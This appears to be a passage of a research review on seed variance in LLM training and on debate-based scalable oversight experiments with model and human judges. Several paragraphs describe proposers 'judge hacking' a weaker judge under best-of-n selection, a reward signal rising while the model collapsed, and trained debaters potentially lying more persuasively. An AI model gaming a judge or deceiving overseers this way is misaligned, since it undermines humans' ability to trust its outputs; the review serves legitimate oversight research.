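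Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computing clusters. On AIME, the best and worst clusters differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over repeated evaluations. Some of this difference is probably still noise. If each cluster's score averages ten evaluations with a standard deviation of 6 points, five identical clusters would typically differ by 4 or 5 points from best to worst. Hardware may well matter, but its effect is probably smaller than 8 points.

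### Published gains that disappeared

Several teams used reinforcement learning to improve DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's worked solutions. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the resulting models on the same hardware and software, tuning the sampling settings for each model. The scores below are percentages averaged over ten evaluations, with standard errors of 1 to about 2 points.

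| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 75.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 72.5 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 79.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, but in the retest none of its three models was significantly better than the model it started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues found the same for STILL-3 and for Light-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved on AIME 2024 but much less on AIME 2025, which suggests that their developers had overfitted to the 2024 test.

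Some of these verdicts may be too harsh. Based on the spreads in the paper's table, STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, and FastCuRL's lead on AIME 2025 is about 2.3. Both leads are probably real for those questions, though 30 questions are too few to say much about other questions. The Open-RS result is more clear-cut.

Every row in the table is also a single trained model, so even DeepScaleR's success may not carry over to another seed.

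How large a gain appears also depends on the baseline. Another group of models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning with a method called Oat-Zero raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 64.3% to 79.4%, but the instruction-tuned version that Qwen's developers had already released scored 82.9%. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero scored higher, at 28.0% compared with 15.7% for the instruction-tuned model. Of the models trained this way, Hochlehnert and colleagues identified only Open Reasoner Zero as consistently better than its instruction-tuned counterpart, with higher scores on five of the six tests.

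A baseline can also look weak because of how researchers test it. Instruction-tuned models lost accuracy when the prompt left out the chat formatting they were trained with, and a low limit on output length cut off long solutions before the answer. A team that tunes these settings for its own model but leaves the baseline on defaults can report a gain even if its training is no better.

### Studies that trained more than once

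A few studies did repeat the training. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) trained models to solve programming-contest problems, rewarding them for passing automatic tests. It compared three levels of test strictness, with three seeds for each. *MLToolBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to do machine-learning engineering. One version received a reward only for the final outcome, while the other also received a score for each tool call.

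Two of the studies used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each problem eight times, then trained it on the solutions that reached the most common answer. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used worked solutions in Greek as its examples.

The largest set of repeated runs comes from *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026). They corrected specific mistakes, such as failing to stop after placing an order, in an agent that operates websites from screenshots. Their main method combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a correct action suggested by a stronger model.

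The table gives standard deviations between runs in percentage points. The figures for Xu and colleagues and for Sahu and Pandey are calculated from the scores and variances they report. The figure for Deshmukh and colleagues is calculated from the standard error mentioned in the first section.

| Study | Model size | Training and test | Runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 32B | Reinforcement learning, programming | 3 for each of 3 rewards | 0.5 or less |
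| Zheng and colleagues | 7B | Same | 3 for each of 3 rewards | 0.7–1.0 |
| Yu and colleagues | 35B | Reinforcement learning, engineering tasks | 3 for each of 2 methods | 0.6 and 1.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | 8B | Supervised on own majority answers, 60 AIME problems | 3 | 2.4 |
| Xu and colleagues | 8B | Same, 175 other maths problems | 3 | 3.5 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | 21–36B | Supervised, Greek reasoning | 3 | 4.4 |
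| Verma | Not given | Reinforcement learning | Not given | About 5 |
| Sahu and Pandey | 35B | Supervised, choosing the right form field | 24 | 18 |
| Sahu and Pandey | 35B | Combined method, stopping after an order | 24 | 22 |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | 7B | Reinforcement learning, hard tool use | 3 | 30 |
| Sahu and Pandey | 35B | Combined method, clicking a search filter | 24 | 36 |

The older warnings clearly apply to some of these set-ups and hardly at all to others. Most of the figures are rough, because three runs are too few to estimate a spread precisely. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the three-run estimate to about six times it. Zheng and colleagues' estimates are more reliable than a single row would be on its own, because the spread was small under all three rewards and at both sizes.

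Verma's figure of 5 points is one practitioner's measurement. The chapter that reports it doesn't describe the model, task or number of runs behind it, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for reinforcement learning in general. Verma's more useful point is that researchers can work out how many seeds a claim needs only from the spread between independent runs, not from the variation between checkpoints of one run.

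### When the seed changes the conclusion

In *Phantom Gains*, whether self-training appeared to work depended on the seed. Accuracy on the 175 maths problems changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points with three different seeds. On AIME, the changes were +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7. A team that trained only once, using the first seed, could have reported an improvement on both tests.

Xu and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of the 60 AIME problems, which limits the sampling error of each score to about 0.6 points. So evaluation noise can't explain these reversals, and most of the variation on AIME reflects real differences between the trained models.

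The best of the Greek team's 15 fine-tuned models scored 76.5% on a 1,000-question test, below the original model's 77.2%. The team spent several weeks treating the shortfall as a problem with the training data and built five more datasets. It then retrained one configuration with only the random seed changed and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. That 7.7-point range was larger than any difference between datasets or recipes that the team had been trying to interpret.

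In the "roughly twice" comparison from the first section, the sampling error is ±3.4 points. If that is a 95% margin, as is usual, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the standard deviation between runs is about 2.5 times as large. The variance between runs would then be more than six times the sampling variance, so "twice" understates how much of the variance came from training.

The weak run did worse partly because it left out the requested final answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. Its score on logic problems was also about 20 points lower. Accuracy depended heavily on the seed, but all three models reasoned in Greek as intended, which was the main purpose of the training.

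### Three data draws and eight seeds

Sahu and Pandey tested whether the variation came from the seed or the training data. For each of three tasks, they collected three separate batches of the agent's behaviour and trained on each batch with the same eight seeds, giving 24 runs per task. They measured how often the agent chose the right action on screenshots from sessions it had not trained on. The table shows the standard deviation from each source, in percentage points.

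| | Stop after an order | Choose the right field | Click the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 79 | 72 | 29 |
| Training data drawn | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| Training seed | 7 | 6.5 | 12 |
| Remaining differences between runs | 18 | 13 | 22 |
| Screenshots tested | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Testing the same model again | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

On the hardest task, clicking a search filter, the choice of data accounts for 48% of the variance. Sahu and Pandey conclude that the seed is never the main source of variation, since it accounts for 10% or less on every task.

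In a crossed design, the seed component contains only the effect that a seed number has consistently across all three batches. If seed 3 raises the result with one batch and lowers it with another, that difference goes into the third row, along with any randomness from the hardware. Repeating the hardest task on the same data with a new seed would involve both components, which have a combined standard deviation of 25 points, practically the same as the 26 points from the data. The 26-point estimate is also very uncertain because it rests on only three batches.

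How much results vary depends heavily on how researchers redraw the data. When Sahu and Pandey took random subsets of one batch instead of collecting new batches, the spread on the hardest task fell from 36 points to 18. None of the 24 subset runs failed completely (scored below 10%), compared with three of ten runs on new batches. A study that only resamples a single dataset could therefore miss failures that would occur in a replication with new data.

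Sahu and Pandey withdrew two of their own findings because of the repeated runs. An early single-seed experiment had shown performance rising steadily from 47% to 82% as they added training examples, but the average of three replications did not rise steadily. They had also concluded from a score of 0 out of 14 that training could not teach the agent to click the filter. With five seeds, the same method scored 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

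### Why the estimates differ

The largest spreads in Sahu and Pandey's study come from very narrow tests. A run that fails to learn where the search filter is will get nearly every relevant screenshot wrong, so adding screenshots doesn't average out the failure. A programming benchmark covers many skills, and a run that does poorly by chance on one kind of problem may do better on another. Zheng and colleagues' results show that an overall score can hide such differences. With the strictest reward, the standard deviation was 0.2 points for the 32B model's pass rate but 3.3 points for the share of hard problems on which it wrote an incorrect program.

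Sahu and Pandey calculate that a single-run comparison would get the sign of a 7.7-point improvement wrong between 33% and 44% of the time. The improvement is a published gain on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, but the variance comes from one click on one website, which limits how far the computer-use figures apply. The spread on the full benchmark is probably smaller, which would make sign errors rarer.

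Small tests can make training look more variable than it is. If a team trained three identical models and tested each once on AIME, sampling alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 5 points. Yu and colleagues scored each model on 250 attempts, which could by itself produce a standard deviation of up to 3 points, yet the scores of their better method differed by only 0.6 points. Perhaps the agent nearly always or nearly never completed most tasks, or using the same evaluation seeds gave the models similar sampling errors. The 0.6 is therefore a doubtful estimate of training variance, but the method's 20.8-point lead is large enough that it still appears better.

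Model size alone doesn't predict the spread between runs, since 35B models appear near both ends of the table. Larger models may still be more stable. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the 32B model varied about half as much as the 7B one, but the two also came from different developers and had different earlier training.

Scores near 0% or 100% have little room to vary, so a small spread on a very easy or very hard test is no evidence that the training is reliable. In an earlier set of five runs, Sahu and Pandey's agent learned to stop after an order 97% of the time, with a standard deviation of 6 points. On a task that required it to find an empty field and write suitable text, it scored 14%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. On the filter task, it scored 53%, with a standard deviation of 35 points.

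Studies also differ in what they change between runs. Yu and colleagues started every run from the same fine-tuned model and varied the order of the tasks and the random choices made during reinforcement learning, so their result doesn't include variation from the earlier fine-tuning. The Greek team varied the order of its data and the initial values of the small set of weights it trained. Only Sahu and Pandey collected new data.

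Averages are least informative when runs split into successes and failures. On the filter task, ten runs seemed to form two groups, with about 40% scoring around 9% and the rest around 80%. The average of about 52% describes neither group. Even if every run within a group scored the same, the split would produce a standard deviation of 35 points. The evidence for two groups is suggestive (p = 0.07). The Greek runs look similar, with two scores near 76% and one near 69%, but three runs are too few to establish a pattern.

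Such a failure is easy to miss with three seeds. If 30% of runs fail, there is a 34% chance that none of the three will, and the study would then report a high score with a small spread. Zheng and colleagues' 18 runs are better evidence of stability. None failed, so the true failure rate is probably below about 15%, assuming the runs are similar enough to pool.

The source of the training signal may matter too, which is especially relevant to oversight. Xu and colleagues repeated their self-training with the correct answers instead of the majority vote. Accuracy on the 175 problems then rose by 5.6 to 6.9 points on every seed, whereas with the vote it rose on one seed and fell on two. Three seeds per method are too few to settle the question, but the comparison suggests that a fallible judge can make training less predictable and less effective.

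They also tried reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward. In the AIME experiment, all three runs used the same data in the same order and collapsed into endless repetition, after one, two and three updates. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the update that damaged the model and the one that completed its collapse, while the share of test answers that reached the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. Someone monitoring only the reward's accuracy would have thought training was going well.

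## Debates between fixed models with a model as judge

Many debate experiments involve no training. Researchers prompt existing models to argue, show the transcript to another model, and count how often this judge is right. Such a study has no variance between training runs, though the arguments and verdicts can differ each time researchers query the models. The results can also change with the questions, the prompts, the judge and the baseline.

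### Debating a story the judge can't read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge saw only their arguments, with labels showing which quotations came from the story.

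When GPT-4-Turbo played the debaters, model judges chose the right answer 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% unaided. A judge that read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between judging unaided and judging with the story. Debate also beat consultancy with every judge on a larger set of 400 questions.

Accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not use labelled quotations, and it was highest when they could only quote. Without quotations, a debater can invent a different story and the judge has no way to check it, so the result applies to debate with checkable evidence.

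The results also depended on less prominent settings. GPT-3.5-Turbo became a clearly worse judge of debates after the second round, while consultancy improved with more rounds, so the gap between debate and consultancy depends on the number of rounds. The debaters submitted whichever of 16 draft arguments a model chose as most persuasive, and accuracy was higher when that model was also the judge. Judges favoured longer arguments and sometimes changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, so Khan and colleagues capped the length and had every debate judged in both orders.

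A small rerun with the original code supports the ranking. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* (Fleming) used GPT-4-Turbo in every role and 40 questions per condition, without choosing among drafts. The judge got 33 of 40 questions right after a debate and 16 unaided. With a consultant, it got 39 right when the consultant defended the right answer and 13 when it defended the wrong one. Fleming gives the consultancy average as 57.5%, but 52 right out of 80 is 65%. Debate's lead is therefore 17.5 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 32.

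### Tasks with nothing hidden

A future supervisor may see everything the AI system sees and still not understand it. To get closer to this situation, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested nine tasks with 128 questions each in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Three tasks hid a text from the judge, five were text-only tasks such as maths and logic with nothing hidden, and one combined text with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued the answers, and four models of different strengths served as judges.

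| Debate compared with | Hidden text | Text-only, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant assigned a side at random | Better | Better |
| Judge answering alone | Better, except with the weakest judge | Worse with the weakest and strongest judges, better with GPT-3.5, unclear with Gemini Pro 1.0 |
| Judge reading the text | Worse | Not applicable |
| Consultant choosing its own side | Worse | About equal with the strongest judge, worse with weaker ones |

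Debate appears to work everywhere in the first row, but the second row is a more demanding test because a developer can always ask the judge directly. Where nothing was hidden, debate had one clear success, but its p-value of 0.037 would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing four judges. On the image task, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

The last row compares open consultancy with a debate in which one side also chose its answer. The choosing model was right on 88% of the hidden-text questions and 84% of the other text questions, so a judge who always agreed with it would have been right equally often. Judges rejected wrong choices much more often in debate than in consultancy, but they also rejected right ones somewhat more often. A developer who mainly fears rewarding errors might reasonably prefer debate even though the judge's overall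 accuracy is no higher.

Kenton and colleagues found little effect from the number of rounds, from choosing the best of four arguments, or from showing the judge worked examples. Asking the judge to reason step by step made no difference or lowered accuracy. Judging with the answers in both orders didn't change average accuracy, which seems to conflict with the earlier advice. But when using a single order, Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first, while Kenton and colleagues randomised its position.

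### Can other protocols use the same comparison?

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that experiments like these don't generalise to other oversight protocols. Judge accuracy under consultancy depends on how often the consultant defends the truth, a rate the experimenter has to assume. Direct answering is also a questionable baseline, because the judge gets less information than in a debate, and nobody knows how to adjust for that. Each new protocol would need its own assumptions, so the scores would not be directly comparable.

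Their agent score difference avoids the assumption by testing an agent on both sides of every question. They tried it on 100 primary-school maths problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The version they report works out as twice the gap between the judge's average belief in truthful advocates and in lying ones. Halving the scores gives gaps of 68 to 71 percentage points for four forms of debate, 61 for a single one-sided argument, and 14 to 18 for consultancy. Without an advocate, the gap between the judge's belief in the true answer and in the false one was 62 points.

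Even on this measure, debate leads consultancy by at least 50 points but the unaided judge by only 7 to 9. The smaller lead might not hold with another hundred problems or another judge.

The researchers think consultancy did badly because questioning the consultant exposed the judge to manipulation. But their consultants also received a different prompt, which told them their arguments didn't have to be correct. Khan and colleagues, whose judges also questioned the consultant, found that extra rounds helped. The new measure makes protocols easier to compare but doesn't remove the effect of prompts.

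### Five pairs of models

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses a format closer to how a developer might label answers for training. A proposer writes its own solution, and a critic, another copy of the same model, says whether it agrees. A weaker judge from the same company sees the problem, solution and arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

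The study used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from coloured grids. It used macro-F1 to measure how well the judge's verdicts matched the solutions' actual correctness. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of approved solutions that were correct with the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. The score for incorrect solutions is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. The table shows gains in points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

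| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate over full consultancy | Critic's opening over solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 |
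| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 2.3 |

In the three pairs that gained, judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A large benefit is unlikely in the two pairs with null results, because the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3.3 points for gpt-oss and 4.6 points for the smaller Qwen pair.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. Kenton et al. and Pallavi Sudhir et al. also found no benefit from longer exchanges. For labelling answers, one critique may be enough, and it takes less compute. It is less clear whether rebuttals matter on harder problems, because the theory behind debate predicts that long exchanges help mainly with problems too complex to settle in one or two steps.

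### The condition for debate to help

The researchers propose that debate helps when the critic is better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when shown only the solution. The judge must also check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was slightly worse than the judge in one and only 0.7 points better in the other.

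Part of this condition follows from arithmetic. If a judge just copies the critic's verdicts, its score will rise by exactly the critic's initial lead over it, regardless of the arguments. In the successful pairs, the judge's score after seeing the critic was within 3 points of the critic's own.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges rely on their own checks. Claude Opus reviewed a sample of transcripts and found that the successful judges had worked through the solution themselves in at least 91% of their correct debate verdicts. The rate for gpt-oss was 31%, down from 82% in consultancy. But the same team later wrote that much of the benefit probably comes from judges "just rubber stamping" a better classifier. The Qwen3.5-35B judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from harder questions, which critics tend to get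 wrong, but a judge can still write out a check without basing its verdict on it.

Five pairs are also very few for finding a rule. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one-in-ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. The researchers considered at least three measures: the judge's own ability, the difference between a model's skill at checking and at solving, and the critic's lead over the judge. If three such measures were independent and unrelated to debate, there would be a 27% chance that at least one fit by luck. The successful pairs were also the most capable, and both puzzle pairs succeeded while two of the three programming pairs failed, so general ability or the type of task could explain the split. The paper calls its condition a well-supported hypothesis within its own experiments, which seems right for the copying mechanism but slightly too strong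 for the rule as a predictor.

### Changing the judge or its prompt

The team reran the largest programming comparison with a stronger judge, with a simpler judge prompt, and with both changes together. The simpler prompt left out the original's instructions to distrust the proposer's defence, work through an example, and find a concrete failing input before rejecting a solution.

| Judge | Gain with original prompt | Gain with simpler prompt |
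|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

The first interval doesn't overlap with any of the others. It covers the uncertainty from drawing different problems, which a reader could easily mistake for the uncertainty about debate itself. Debate's score stayed between 0.833 and 0.847, while consultancy's rose from 0.692 to 0.820. Half of the original 14-point gain therefore came from a prompt that made the smaller judge unusually bad at consultancy. With gpt-oss, however, a simpler prompt lowered the scores in all four formats, partly because the judge more often returned verdicts that the software couldn't read.

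Results depend on the judge in other studies too. In one condition of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Neither change is convincing alone, but the difference between them is about 2.7 standard errors. This figure overstates the evidence if the two judges were chosen because they differed. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models try to settle their disagreement together. The cooperative format did 6.3% better with the weakest judge but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger ones.

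Faulty questions can distort results even more. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes its team's earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks. Judges approved 90% of the solutions labelled incorrect after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The researchers traced this to vague instructions and broken tests, which made sensible programs count as wrong. They found problems in 57% of the tasks and left the benchmark out of their main results. Their review independently found nine of ten bugs that users had already reported, which makes dropping the dataset after a bad result less suspicious than it would normally be.

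### What the maths questions added

The team initially left out maths because the pilot maths debates didn't fit the grading. In one, the proposer reached the right number through a step it had not proved, and the critic did not challenge it. A benchmark that checks only the final number would mark the critic as correct.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) later added three sets of competition problems, which still have graded final answers. The macro-F1 scores below are out of 100.

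| Debater and judge | Full debate | Critic's opening | Full consultancy | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 69.0 | 70.9 | 53.5 | 64.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 74.6 | 72.7 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 57.5 | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 |

Debate now helped the gpt-oss judge compared with full consultancy, which it had not done in programming. But the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues found that consultancy made judges agree too readily with wrong solutions, so debate's apparent gain probably comes mostly from the consultant's speeches making the judge worse. When the baseline is the solution alone, full debate's lead shrinks from 15.5 points to 4.9 for the larger Qwen pair and becomes a 5-point deficit for the smaller pair.

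The maths results make the condition somewhat more credible, since the larger Qwen pair succeeded again and the smaller one again showed no clear gain. However, all three pairs had already appeared in the programming experiment, so the maths results add no new pairs. A commenter also pointed out that debaters and judges from the same family may share blind spots. Pairing a critic with a judge from another company would be a better test.

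Another commenter worried that macro-F1 favours a judge that approves and rejects in more equal numbers, even if it is guessing. Elasky and colleagues replied that this could explain only about one point of the large Qwen pair's 14-point gain in programming. Measured by accuracy, that gain is 7.6 points (5.2 to 9.7). In maths, the same pair gained 15.5 points in macro-F1 but 2.5 points in accuracy (1.0 to 4.1). Macro-F1 gives correct and incorrect solutions equal weight even when one kind is rare. This suits a developer who wants to catch rare errors, but readers could easily take a 15.5-point gain to mean 15.5 more correct verdicts per hundred.

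### Imitating training by choosing the best sample

The studies so far test whether debate improves verdicts. Arcadia Alignment examined how rewarding the proposer for winning might affect it, without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each, and a weaker judge gave a probability that the solution was correct. The team then calculated which solutions a best-of-n proposer would submit if it drew n at random, with replacement, and kept the one the judge rated highest.

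If r is a solution's rank in a pool of N, with the best ranked N, its chance of selection is

> (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With a pool of 50 and n = 10, the top solution's chance of being selected rises from 2% to 18%. A larger n selects more strongly for solutions the judge scores highly, as longer training might. The critic's critiques can be selected in the same way, favoring those that lower the judge's score. The proposer's solutions are then compared by their expected scores against those critiques. The team measured proposer accuracy, the probability that the selected solution is correct.

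The 28 main questions came from programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in the language Lean. On the programming questions, selecting solutions with the judge alone led to judge hacking: the proposer's win rate rose but its accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented this. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the proofs. For proofs, letting the proposer reason at greater length worked better than debate.

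Arcadia Alignment had chosen questions that Sonnet solved in at most 60% of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement. As a check, it drew 30 questions at random from those that Sonnet solved sometimes but not always in 50 attempts. The general pattern held, with a larger benefit from rebuttals on the puzzles. This makes it less likely that the original choice of questions produced the result. Both sets exclude questions where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Choosing among attempts can't help on those, so the average gain across a whole benchmark would be smaller.

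### Why the value of a stronger critic remains unknown

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to average proposer accuracy, though it seemed to help slightly in programming debates with rebuttals. To test whether this benefit was real, the team used a nested bootstrap. They repeatedly resampled the questions, then each question's solutions, then each solution's critiques, and recalculated the benefit each time, using the same resampled items with and without critic selection. The 95% intervals were too wide to distinguish a small benefit from none.

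Mild selection barely changes which solutions win, so any benefit is small. Strong selection could have a larger effect, but it makes the estimate depend on a few extreme critiques. At best-of-10, a pool of 50 critiques has an effective sample size of about ten. The programming result also comes from only ten questions. Critic selection helped on five of them, where stronger critics found an input that broke the program, and hurt on at least one, where even the strongest critic failed to find such an input. Sampling costs about $500 per question, so 100 questions would cost around $50,000.

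The comparison also mixes two uses of extra critiques: averaging over them and choosing the harshest. Even the "unselected" critic's score was an average over the whole pool, which is much steadier than a score from one critique. In a follow-up, a team member found that averaging had a large effect, while choosing the harshest critique added little except in programming debates with rebuttals. A training run that samples one critique per solution would not benefit from averaging.

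### From fixed models to training

These experiments are direct evidence for a developer who wants to label a fixed model's answers. For training, they show only whether the judge's verdicts are informative at the start of training. Arcadia Alignment argues that success with best-of-n is necessary, but not sufficient, for reinforcement learning to work. "Necessary" seems too strong, because best-of-n can choose only among arguments that a model already produces, while a trained critic might learn to find counterexamples that appear in none of the 50 samples. Training could also spread a trick for fooling the judge from one question to the rest, and best-of-n can't reveal this because it selects within each question separately.

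The debaters' existing honesty also complicates these results. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, and reduced this by changing the prompts and using more plausible wrong answers. Some of the advantage of arguing for the correct answer may therefore come from the debaters' tendency to avoid lying. Training them to win could weaken that tendency, and the judge would then face debaters that lie more effectively than any in these tests.

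An experiment with fixed models also cannot show how much trained models would vary. The nested bootstrap accounts for variation across questions, solutions and critiques, but not across training seeds.

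## Experiments with human judges

Experiments with human judges are harder to repeat than experiments with model judges. A model can judge the same transcript a thousand times, but a person who has learned the answer to a question can't judge it afresh. Each verdict may also take 10 or 20 minutes of paid time. The studies below had between 19 and 507 judges, and their conclusions changed several times between 2022 and 2026.

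### From no effect to ten points

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments with questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test about long stories. Judges saw arguments for competing answers but had only 90 seconds with the full story. Debaters made one argument each in the first experiment and could also respond to each other in the second. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023).

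Michael and colleagues used the same test and got a positive result. Their 19 participants, all at New York University, took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student. The judge saw only the arguments and short verified quotations from the story. After each round, the judge could question the debaters and then either give a verdict or continue, which slightly lowered their score. Consultancy worked the same way, with the consultant's side picked at random. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04).

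| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | Full text for 90 seconds | Only the passages that debaters quoted |
| Length of debate | One or two turns | Until the judge stopped it, 2.7 rounds on average |
| Judge's questions | None | After every round |
| Comparison | Judging without a debate | Consultancy |

The debaters' skill may also differ, since Michael and colleagues recruited competitive debaters. Any of these changes, or a combination, could explain the new result. For example, being able to question the debaters may matter a lot to a judge who can't see the story and hardly at all to one who can look things up. Four two-way changes allow 16 designs, and these experiments tested only two, which differ in all four ways. Finding the cause would require testing some of the designs in between with the same questions and debaters.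 With model judges, hiding the text mattered a great deal and extra rounds mattered little, which hints at the cause, but people may not behave like models.

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 argue before the same human judges, who were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. They suggest that debate works better as debaters become more skilled, while consultancy works worse. GPT-4 was less skilled than the human consultants at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies where it defended the wrong answer and 74% of those where it defended the right one, whereas human consultants defending the wrong answer misled them 40% of the time. But two kinds of debater are too few to establish a trend, and judges' accuracy with GPT-4 did not differ significantly from their accuracy with humans in either debate or consultancy. Khan and colleagues, who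 optimised their model debaters for persuasiveness, later found that people judging the debates were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% unaided.

### One judge's verdicts are not independent

The 2023 accuracies correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in the debates and 25 in the consultancies. The 95% interval for debate's accuracy advantage over consultancy runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points, and one more wrong verdict in the debates would have raised the p-value to 0.06.

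Even this interval assumes that the 250 verdicts are independent, which usually makes an interval too narrow when judges give several verdicts each. A careful reader is more likely than a careless one to be right each time, so verdicts from the same judge tend to resemble each other. In the extreme case, where every judge is either always right or always wrong, ten judges giving 15 verdicts each would provide only ten pieces of information about judges in general, because a judge's other 14 verdicts would add nothing to the first.

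In the 2023 study, different verdicts also involved the same debaters, stories and sometimes questions. Michael and colleagues found little sign that the choice of story or question determined the outcome. When they fitted a statistical model that gave each judge a separate level of skill, the p-value rose slightly, to 0.0487. The model did not account for differences between debaters.

The timing is harder to correct for, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the set of participants changed in between. By then the judges had practised on debates, which could have made them better judges in general or only better at judging debates. A replication that randomly assigned judges to the two formats from the start could easily find debate ahead by only a few points.

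### Answering what one knows and deferring otherwise

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model. The pairs did better than either people or the model alone, and the researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages, and each additional message was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer. People who restarted the conversation at least once also did worse. The same patterns appeared in a replication Bowman's team had run with a stronger model.

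We would expect this if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. In an invented example, a person working alone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses among four options on the other 60, for a total of 55. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. By answering the 40 familiar questions and copying the model on the rest, the person scores 40 + 42 = 82, well above what either scores alone, without finding a flaw in any of the model's arguments. If the questions are so hard that the person knows only five, the same strategy scores about 71 or 72, and the person accepts every mistake the model makes on the other 95.

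On QuALITY, where Bowman's participants had five minutes per question and could not read the whole story, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy. Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy would not have worked there, because nobody could already know the answers. The improvement on QuALITY therefore needs another explanation, which may be that people got useful information from the model.

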